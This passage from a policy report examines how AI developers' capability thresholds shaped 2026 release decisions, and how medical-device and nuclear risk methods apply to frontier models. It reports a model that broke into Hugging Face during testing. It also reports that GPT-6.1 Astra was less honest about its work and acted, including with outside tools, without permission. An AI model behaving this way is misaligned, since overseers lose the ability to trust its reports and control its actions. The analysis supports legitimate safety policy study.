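### OpenAI changes its framework

On August 18, while staff were still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach covering safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Constantin reported that most of the existing text dated from December 2023, and that OpenAI thought the text no longer fitted the systems it was building.

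The two reasons for the rewrite were Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It had not been monitoring the model that broke in because, as its chief scientist acknowledged, it had underestimated what that model could do. A capability threshold gives no protection if the company misjudges which models are near it.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. The break-in therefore caused much of that summer's slowdown, and OpenAI might have slowed down even without a threshold for hacking.

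OpenAI still judged Astra under its existing framework. The changes it announced added requirements, whereas Anthropic's February rewrite had relaxed its rule. But because OpenAI announced the revision while Astra was under review, outsiders were unsure which rules would apply to the next model, and the next decision came within six weeks.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had scrapped a release planned for October and would concentrate on making later models safer. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported that OpenAI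 had chosen not to release the model.

OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company's researchers raised these concerns during internal tests, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

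OpenAI thus cancelled the release because of the model's behavior, whereas its thresholds concern capabilities. The hacking threshold may still have affected the decision indirectly. OpenAI requires a very high standard of alignment from a "Critical" model, since one that ignores limits could do serious damage even if no user wants it to. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, in which case it had to meet that standard.

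OpenAI had made a similar decision before. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. The company cut off access and used what it had learned to build new tests. A threshold could not have prompted that decision, because the relevant tests did not exist yet.

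### Google and Anthropic hold models back

On September 30, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. It planned a limited release instead, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The restriction doesn't show that Google found that the model had reached a critical capability level, because a company can limit a release on other safety grounds.

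Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models, and it had limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. Researchers would have six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, so it will judge for itself when the filters are ready.

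The pause came nine months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. This is evidence that a company may stop even if it hasn't bound itself in advance. The promise may still have been useful, because a company without one is free to carry on. In August, three months before the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

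### Did the thresholds make a difference?

Six of the ten decisions in the table restricted, delayed or cancelled a release. Of these, only the delay of GPT-6 Astra clearly followed from a published capability threshold, and OpenAI released that model four weeks after its first warning. None of the ten decisions shows a capability threshold permanently keeping a model off the market. Thresholds had more influence on the conditions of release, such as the protections on Opus 4 and the monitoring of Astra.

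OpenAI says the framework worked as intended. It had written the framework before models were this capable, so that staff would know what to look for and what to do when they found it. The company says it followed the same approach in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level for biology. Altman also said that OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety.

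The events of August partly support this account. Staff did not have to argue from scratch about whether a model that might be "Critical" needed tighter security. OpenAI also accepted delays at a time when its main competitor saw no need to slow down and both companies were preparing to go public.

Critics mostly welcomed the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that OpenAI had made it alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead regulation, and said that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's said it was strange even to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether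 a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers when the company cancelled its next model. He wrote that without mandatory standards, the public is "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) reproduced his post on a discussion forum.

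The critics' case is strongest where a company has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Maestro implant's targets were numbers, so anyone could see that it had missed them. OpenAI's leaders found that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk "sufficiently", and no outsider could show whether the safeguards met that standard. Amodei accepts part of this criticism and has suggested that new legislation could let a federal body determine when a pause is warranted.

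Companies can also have commercial reasons for a decision that looks cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive hacking tools as a critical source of revenue, so giving Astra's strongest hacking features to a few partners may have attracted customers as well as reduced risk. A restriction is better evidence of restraint when it costs the company sales. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and pausing Anthropic's releases probably cost more than limiting access to a hacking tool, but neither company said it acted because a model had crossed a capability threshold.

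### Decisions that outsiders never see

The public record probably understates how often thresholds work. A developer that expects its next model to reach a weapons threshold might remove dangerous material from the training data and build better filters months ahead. If the model then passes its final tests and is released on schedule, outsiders see an ordinary release. OpenAI strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch after February 2026, when it first treated a model as "High" for hacking. The threshold may have influenced all of those launches without delaying any.

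Outsiders are more likely to notice a delay if they already expect a release. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests, as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports. People noticed because the company had planned to release it the following week. OpenAI published the weights in August. If it had never mentioned the model, it could have run the same tests without outsiders knowing about the delay.

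Failures can be just as hard to see. If staff interpret a borderline result generously, or replace a test with an easier one, the public also sees an ordinary release. A count of public delays therefore can't show how often thresholds change decisions, or how often companies get around them.

Evaluators who work inside a company could help fill this gap. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. If that access also covers draft test reports and cancelled launches, these evaluators could record borderline decisions that the company never announces.

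## Where the device method fails for systems without a fixed use

Even with independent evaluators inside every company, AI developers would struggle to follow the device method as written, because each step starts from the device's intended use. People can use a frontier model for almost any task a person can do at a computer.

### What each step takes from the intended use

A device's intended use is the one its maker describes in the specifications, instructions and other information. For the morphine pump, it might be to deliver painkillers to adults in hospital under the control of trained nurses. The engineers know from that description how large a dosing error the patients can survive, how noisy the room will be and what training the operator has had. If the maker adds use at home, the engineers must also consider power cuts, curious children and patients who change their own dose.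 They also need the description to identify foreseeable misuse, which they do by asking how people are likely to depart from the instructions.

| Step | What a pump maker gets from the intended use | What a frontier developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards | The ways that delivering a drug can go wrong | Every task the model can do, including tasks nobody has tried |
| Estimating who is exposed | Patients on the pump and the staff around them | Users, their victims and bystanders, in unknown numbers |
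| Choosing a comparator | Other pumps, or a nurse with a syringe | A different alternative for each task |
| Weighing benefits | Pain relief for the patients who bear the risk | Many benefits to many groups, mostly unmeasured |

A developer can declare that its model is for writing, programming and research, but this rules out very few uses. *Open Problems* (Ziosi and colleagues) adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the instructions, tools and other software that people combine it with.

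The lack of a single comparator also leaves the benefit unclear. A model that advises on drug doses might be safer than a web search and more dangerous than a pharmacist. When the same model writes software, neither comparison applies. The developer would need a separate comparison for each task and a way to combine the results into one release decision.

### How the FDA treats language models

In the US, software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee meeting that November, explains that general-purpose models usually fall outside this definition. But a company that adapts one to diagnose patients may be making a device. The FDA also excludes low-risk wellness products sold without a claim to diagnose or treat a disease, according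 to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision-Making Tools*. Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical chatbots, and only the one that claimed its chatbot treats depression would need the FDA's permission.

The FDA told the committee that it may struggle to confirm the limits of a generative device's intended use, because the model can produce outputs on many subjects. If it cannot confirm them, it may be unable to decide how risky the device is and which requirements apply. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists further reasons the agency has since given, including open-ended inputs and later changes to the underlying model.

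In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted the doctor to check first for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms got worse.

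The FDA then asked what would change if the maker widened the chatbot's use in stages:

1. People with a diagnosis of depression could buy it without a prescription.
2. It could diagnose and treat depression by itself.
3. It could diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness in people who had never seen a clinician.

Each stage removes information that the risk analysis needs. Without a prescription, no doctor decides whether the chatbot suits the patient. Once the chatbot makes its own diagnoses, nobody has confirmed that users have the condition it treats, and in the last stage the condition is unspecified. The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and wanted evidence that an autonomous version would do as well as one with human involvement. It also warned that the product's function could drift from its intended use.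 *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reported that members "seemed shocked and, at times, lost for words" over the agency's questions.

The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots, although many people already use them for support. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two researchers told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists and that language models can reinforce delusions. At the time of the meeting, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health conditions, so everyone using generative AI for this purpose outside clinical trials was using a product that the agency had not authorized for it.

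### Testing competence instead of every use

The FDA proposed a partial solution in August 2026. It conceded in a discussion paper that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual tests on a representative sample. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running it alongside real care. The FDA would judge the finished product rather than the general model inside it.

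Exams work for doctors partly because people who have one skill tend to have related ones, so a doctor who passes can usually also tell when a question makes no sense. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the 2025 committee that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but could fail to recognize impossible questions while expressing high confidence. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside it than of how a doctor will.

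The discussion paper also has a risk grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this with ISO's combination of probability and severity, since an error is more likely to cause harm when nobody reviews it. But Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should develop the design requirements behind its acceptance criteria, a question Lenz thinks should arguably come first. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) says it is unclear how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

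The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It offered the same trade in its benefit-risk guidance, though Lenz has found it reluctant to follow through. Monitoring suits a therapy chatbot, whose failures would show up in individual patients, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that might happen once.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion and took comments until October 19.

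### ISO's guidance on machine learning

ISO has kept the intended use as the starting point for devices that learn from data. Its supplement on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, mostly extends the later steps. In the final draft of August 2025, ISO advises makers to set acceptance criteria while they are developing the concept and to keep test data separate from training data. If safety requires it, makers should also plan how to monitor the device after sale and decide what would trigger retraining. The plan may include a way to return to an earlier version.

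Some of the device method would help frontier developers. ISO asks makers to consider how much a device does without human action, because a user who has stopped following events is less able to step in. It also notes that makers may have to judge some machine learning risks by severity alone.

The tests in the draft still depend on a fixed task. To look for bias in a diagnostic device, a maker can submit a patient's record, change only the age or race, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the device works worse for some patients, the maker can exclude them from the intended use. A frontier developer could run the same bias test on one task, but it would have thousands of others to check.

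ISO offers "no specific guidance" beyond what it gives for other devices on the policy for acceptable risk, the evaluation of individual risks and the benefit-risk analysis. That is reasonable for software that reads brain scans, since doctors already know the harm a missed stroke can do. But it leaves frontier developers without help on the steps they find hardest.

### Hazards that nobody can list

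One systematic way to build a hazard list is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply a set of guide words to each function of a system. For the pump's flow, "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" produce four faults to investigate. Five functions and four guide words give 20 combinations, and a small team can examine them all.

The method needs a design intent that the system can deviate from. An engineer can say what "more flow" means, but it is unclear what "more" would mean for a model that will do whatever its user asks. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier models strain such methods, which engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems. Developers can start from published lists of AI risks instead, though a long list can look more complete than it is.

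Incident records can give a rough idea of how much a list is missing. Suppose a company has *n* reports, and *f* of them describe a kind of incident that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

*f* / *n*.

If a pump maker has 2,000 incident reports and ten of them each describe a problem that appears in no other report, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new problem is 0.5%. If an AI developer has 200 reports and 50 such problems, the chance is 25% (both sets of numbers are invented). The estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones, which stops being true when the developer releases a more capable model. AI incident databases are also a biased sample because they rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized events instead of the most frequent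 or severe ones.

Pump makers, like AI developers, can't list every hazard, and ISO asks them to identify only known and foreseeable ones. But nearly all faults in a pump's flow lead to a few harms, mainly too much of the drug or too little. A monitor on the patient's breathing can therefore catch an overdose whose cause nobody predicted. AI developers can similarly limit what a model can reach and watch for bad outcomes, such as unauthorized access to another computer, whatever the cause. These safeguards cover far less when the harm happens outside the developer's systems, as when someone uses the model's advice in a private laboratory.

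### Harms that strike together and have no clear limit

ISO's sample severity scale ends at "catastrophic", meaning death. It has no separate class for a million deaths, because one pump normally injures one patient at a time. A maker that knows the risk of death per infusion can multiply it by the number of infusions to get the expected number of deaths, and the actual number will usually be close.

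The device method doesn't work when harms happen at the same time. Suppose each of ten hospitals in a region loses its computers to an attack for one week every ten years. If the attacks are unrelated, the region loses an average of one hospital-week a year, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. Now suppose all ten use software with the same flaw, a model helps criminals find it, and all ten hospitals lose their computers in the same week once a decade. The average is still one hospital-week a year, but the patients have nowhere to go and more of them die. In the device formula, P2 (the chance that a hazardous situation leads to harm) is higher because the situations happen at the same time.

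Averages are also unreliable when the largest possible harm is unknown. In the invented figures below, incidents that do ten times as much damage are one-fifth as common.

| Damage per incident | Incidents a year | Average damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | $100 million |
| $10 million | 20 | $200 million |
| $100 million | 4 | $400 million |
| $1 billion | 0.8 | $800 million |
| $10 billion | 0.16 | $1.6 billion |
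| $100 billion | 0.032 | $3.2 billion |

The total is $6.3 billion a year, and about half of it comes from the last row. Yet there is a 73% chance that no incident of that size would happen in ten years, so a developer could keep perfect records for a decade and still miss about half the risk. Adding a row for $1 trillion incidents would double the total, so the estimate depends mainly on the largest incident size the analyst includes.

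If incidents ten times as bad were 20 times as rare, each row would add half as much as the one above, and the total would never exceed $200 million, however many rows the analyst added. Device injuries probably come closer to this pattern, but nobody has enough data to know which pattern AI harms follow.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by limiting the chance of a large incident instead of the average damage. In the table, the chance of at least one incident of $10 billion or more in a given year is 17.5%, and adding the trillion-dollar row raises it only to 18%. The developer still has to estimate how often large incidents happen, but the result depends less on the worst case imaginable.

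### A comparator that keeps moving

Device makers use the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice, as evidence of what risk is acceptable. This works for infusion pumps because hospitals have used similar ones for decades and regulators have the injury reports. A new pump that matches the existing ones is probably about as safe as they are, and people have already examined and accepted their safety record.

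The latest AI models have not been in use long enough for reliable evidence of harm to accumulate. Suppose that takes 18 months and a company releases a model every four months. When the company compares its sixth model with the fifth, it has full evidence only on the first. It can show that the sixth is no worse than the fifth without knowing whether the fifth was safe.

Developers also choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that they compare new models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or competitors' models. Suppose criminals succeed in 3% of attacks with a new model, compared with 1% using the tools of 2021, 2.8% using the company's last model and 3.2% using a competitor's. The new model then adds two percentage points of risk compared with 2021 and 0.2 points compared with the company's last model, but looks slightly safer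 than the competitor's.

ISO recognizes a version of this problem in its machine learning draft. A novel device can change the state of the art, so the maker should consider how novel the device is when judging the overall residual risk. For a frontier model, that would mean asking for stronger evidence the more the model differs from systems with a track record.

A moving comparator is more useful for safeguards. FAR.AI's comparison of four models, for example, showed that much stronger protection was feasible than the weakest model had. Device makers must update their criteria whenever a safer alternative appears. If AI developers did the same, a company with a weak filter would have to improve it or explain why it could not, and competition would push standards up.

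### Harm before the release decision

ISO places the final review before commercial distribution. A prototype pump on a laboratory bench can shock an engineer, but it cannot overdose anyone until someone connects it to a patient. The device system has an earlier check for that step. In the US, a company generally needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board before it tests a high-risk device on people.

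A frontier model can cause harm before the company releases it. Staff use new models to write code and run experiments, so a model that acts against instructions could damage the company's systems or weaken the safeguards on the next model. Testing can also cause harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where a test meant to measure the danger exposed another company to it.

Developers can fix much of this by making the decision earlier. The natural counterpart to approval for a clinical trial is a review before a model first gets access to tools, company code or the internet. OpenAI's new reviews before staff use are a step in this direction. But a model can already act during reinforcement learning, when the company has only partial results about its abilities. The company has to base permissions for that stage on a forecast of those abilities, with a margin in case the forecast is too low.

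The criteria must also change for internal use. The developer mostly asks what outsiders could do with a model when deciding on a public release, but even if no criminal ever gets access to a model used internally, the developer has to ask which systems it can reach and whether staff could stop it.

### Declaring and enforcing narrower uses

The simplest response is to give the model a fixed use. UpDoc, a medical software company, did this with a product that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. Patients report their data to a language model by voice or chat, and the software carries out a treatment plan that their healthcare provider specified. The FDA cleared the product through the 510(k) route in December 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

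When the use is this narrow, the device method works again. Engineers can list ways the software could go wrong, such as recording a blood sugar reading incorrectly or giving an instruction that is not in the plan. They also know who the patients are, what care those patients would otherwise get and how to measure whether their diabetes improves.

UpDoc says its product is the first medical software with a patient-facing language model to get clearance. Yet a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI-enabled device. Both statements could be true if the FDA does not consider the language model integral to the software's function, which its definition of a generative AI-enabled device requires.

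Narrowing the use makes the device method work for the product, but not for the general model it is built on, which other customers can still use for other purposes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has suggested developers of general models could file confidential information, which the agency would consult when reviewing products built on those models. This would help the agency judge the diabetes software, but it would not establish whether the general model should be released.

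A frontier developer could limit what its model is used for, but it would have to enforce the limit. Anthropic came close to this when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Such a restriction restores a known group of users and a measurable benefit, such as the number of flaws they repair. It also gives up most of the value of a general model, including uses nobody has thought of, so companies are unlikely to keep it for long without a strong reason.

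### Analysing a few severe scenarios

Another reply is that developers don't need a complete list. If a few kinds of catastrophe account for most of the risk, as in the damage table, a developer can study those closely and leave minor harms to ordinary monitoring. SaferAI's risk models and the companies' own thresholds already work roughly this way.

The results are more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. Suppose a company will accept a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If the risks from the scenarios it has studied add up to three in 10,000, the model fails, regardless of what the company missed. If they add up to one in 20,000, the model passes only if the unstudied scenarios add less than another one in 20,000.

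The company can roughly estimate how many severe scenarios it has missed by asking two teams to list them separately. If each team lists 20 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the teams have found 30. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed nuclear engineers how much the choice of scenarios matters. US safety rules in the 1970s concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and engineers had studied severe accidents in detail. The accident began with a more ordinary failure, after which a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Engineers had given too little attention to accidents of this kind.

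### Borrowing from nuclear power

Nuclear power may seem a better model than medical devices, because its worst accidents are rare and severe, and harm people who never chose the risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. It finds that in these established industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove they meet it.

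US nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radiation release is below one in a million. Britain relies less on numbers. Its operators submit safety cases showing that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

AI developers could set limits on events that tend to precede a catastrophe, as nuclear regulators do with core damage. Core damage can happen without killing anyone, but it comes before most of the disasters regulators fear. For an AI developer, such events could include the theft of model weights, a model's escape from a test environment or a safeguard that fails undetected. These happen more often than catastrophes, so the developer would learn sooner if its estimates were wrong. This partly solves the problem of unbounded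 harm, because the developer can count these events without knowing how bad the worst outcome could be.

Nuclear licensing also deals with harm before release. An operator needs a licence to build a reactor and to run it, so regulators examine the reactor's dangers before it is built.

The numerical estimates are harder to transfer. A reactor has one use, stays in one place and contains pumps and valves whose failure rates engineers have measured for decades. Even so, estimates of a reactor's meltdown risk can be too low. At least five power reactors have suffered core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the US limit, though some of the reactors were old designs under other countries' rules. Three of the five melted down together at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami about 14 metres high hit a plant whose owner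 had prepared for one of less than six metres. An analyst who assumed that the reactors and their backup generators would fail independently would have considered three meltdowns at once almost impossible.

Nuclear practice is therefore most useful for deciding who sets the limit, when the review happens and which early events to count. It does little to help complete the list of hazards. A regulator that took years to license a reactor design would also need a much faster process for models that change every few months. Behrens and Özcan write that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features.

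### When the device method fails for devices

The device system can fail even when a device has a fixed use. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip, had one purpose and a well-defined group of patients, and surgeons could count its failures because each one led to another operation. It reached the US market through comparisons with older devices, a route that did not require a clinical trial. The comparisons did not reveal the danger that the hip's metal surfaces would shed particles into the surrounding tissue.

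Australia's joint registry, which tracks what happens to patients after surgery, reported an unusually high failure rate for DePuy's ASR hip implants in 2007. DePuy recalled them worldwide in August 2010, when about 93,000 people had one. In British registry data, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time allowed 10% in ten years.

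The registry revealed what premarket review had missed, but the recall took another three years. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, so makers now have to supply evidence on the hip itself. AI developers have no equivalent registry of people harmed by their models.
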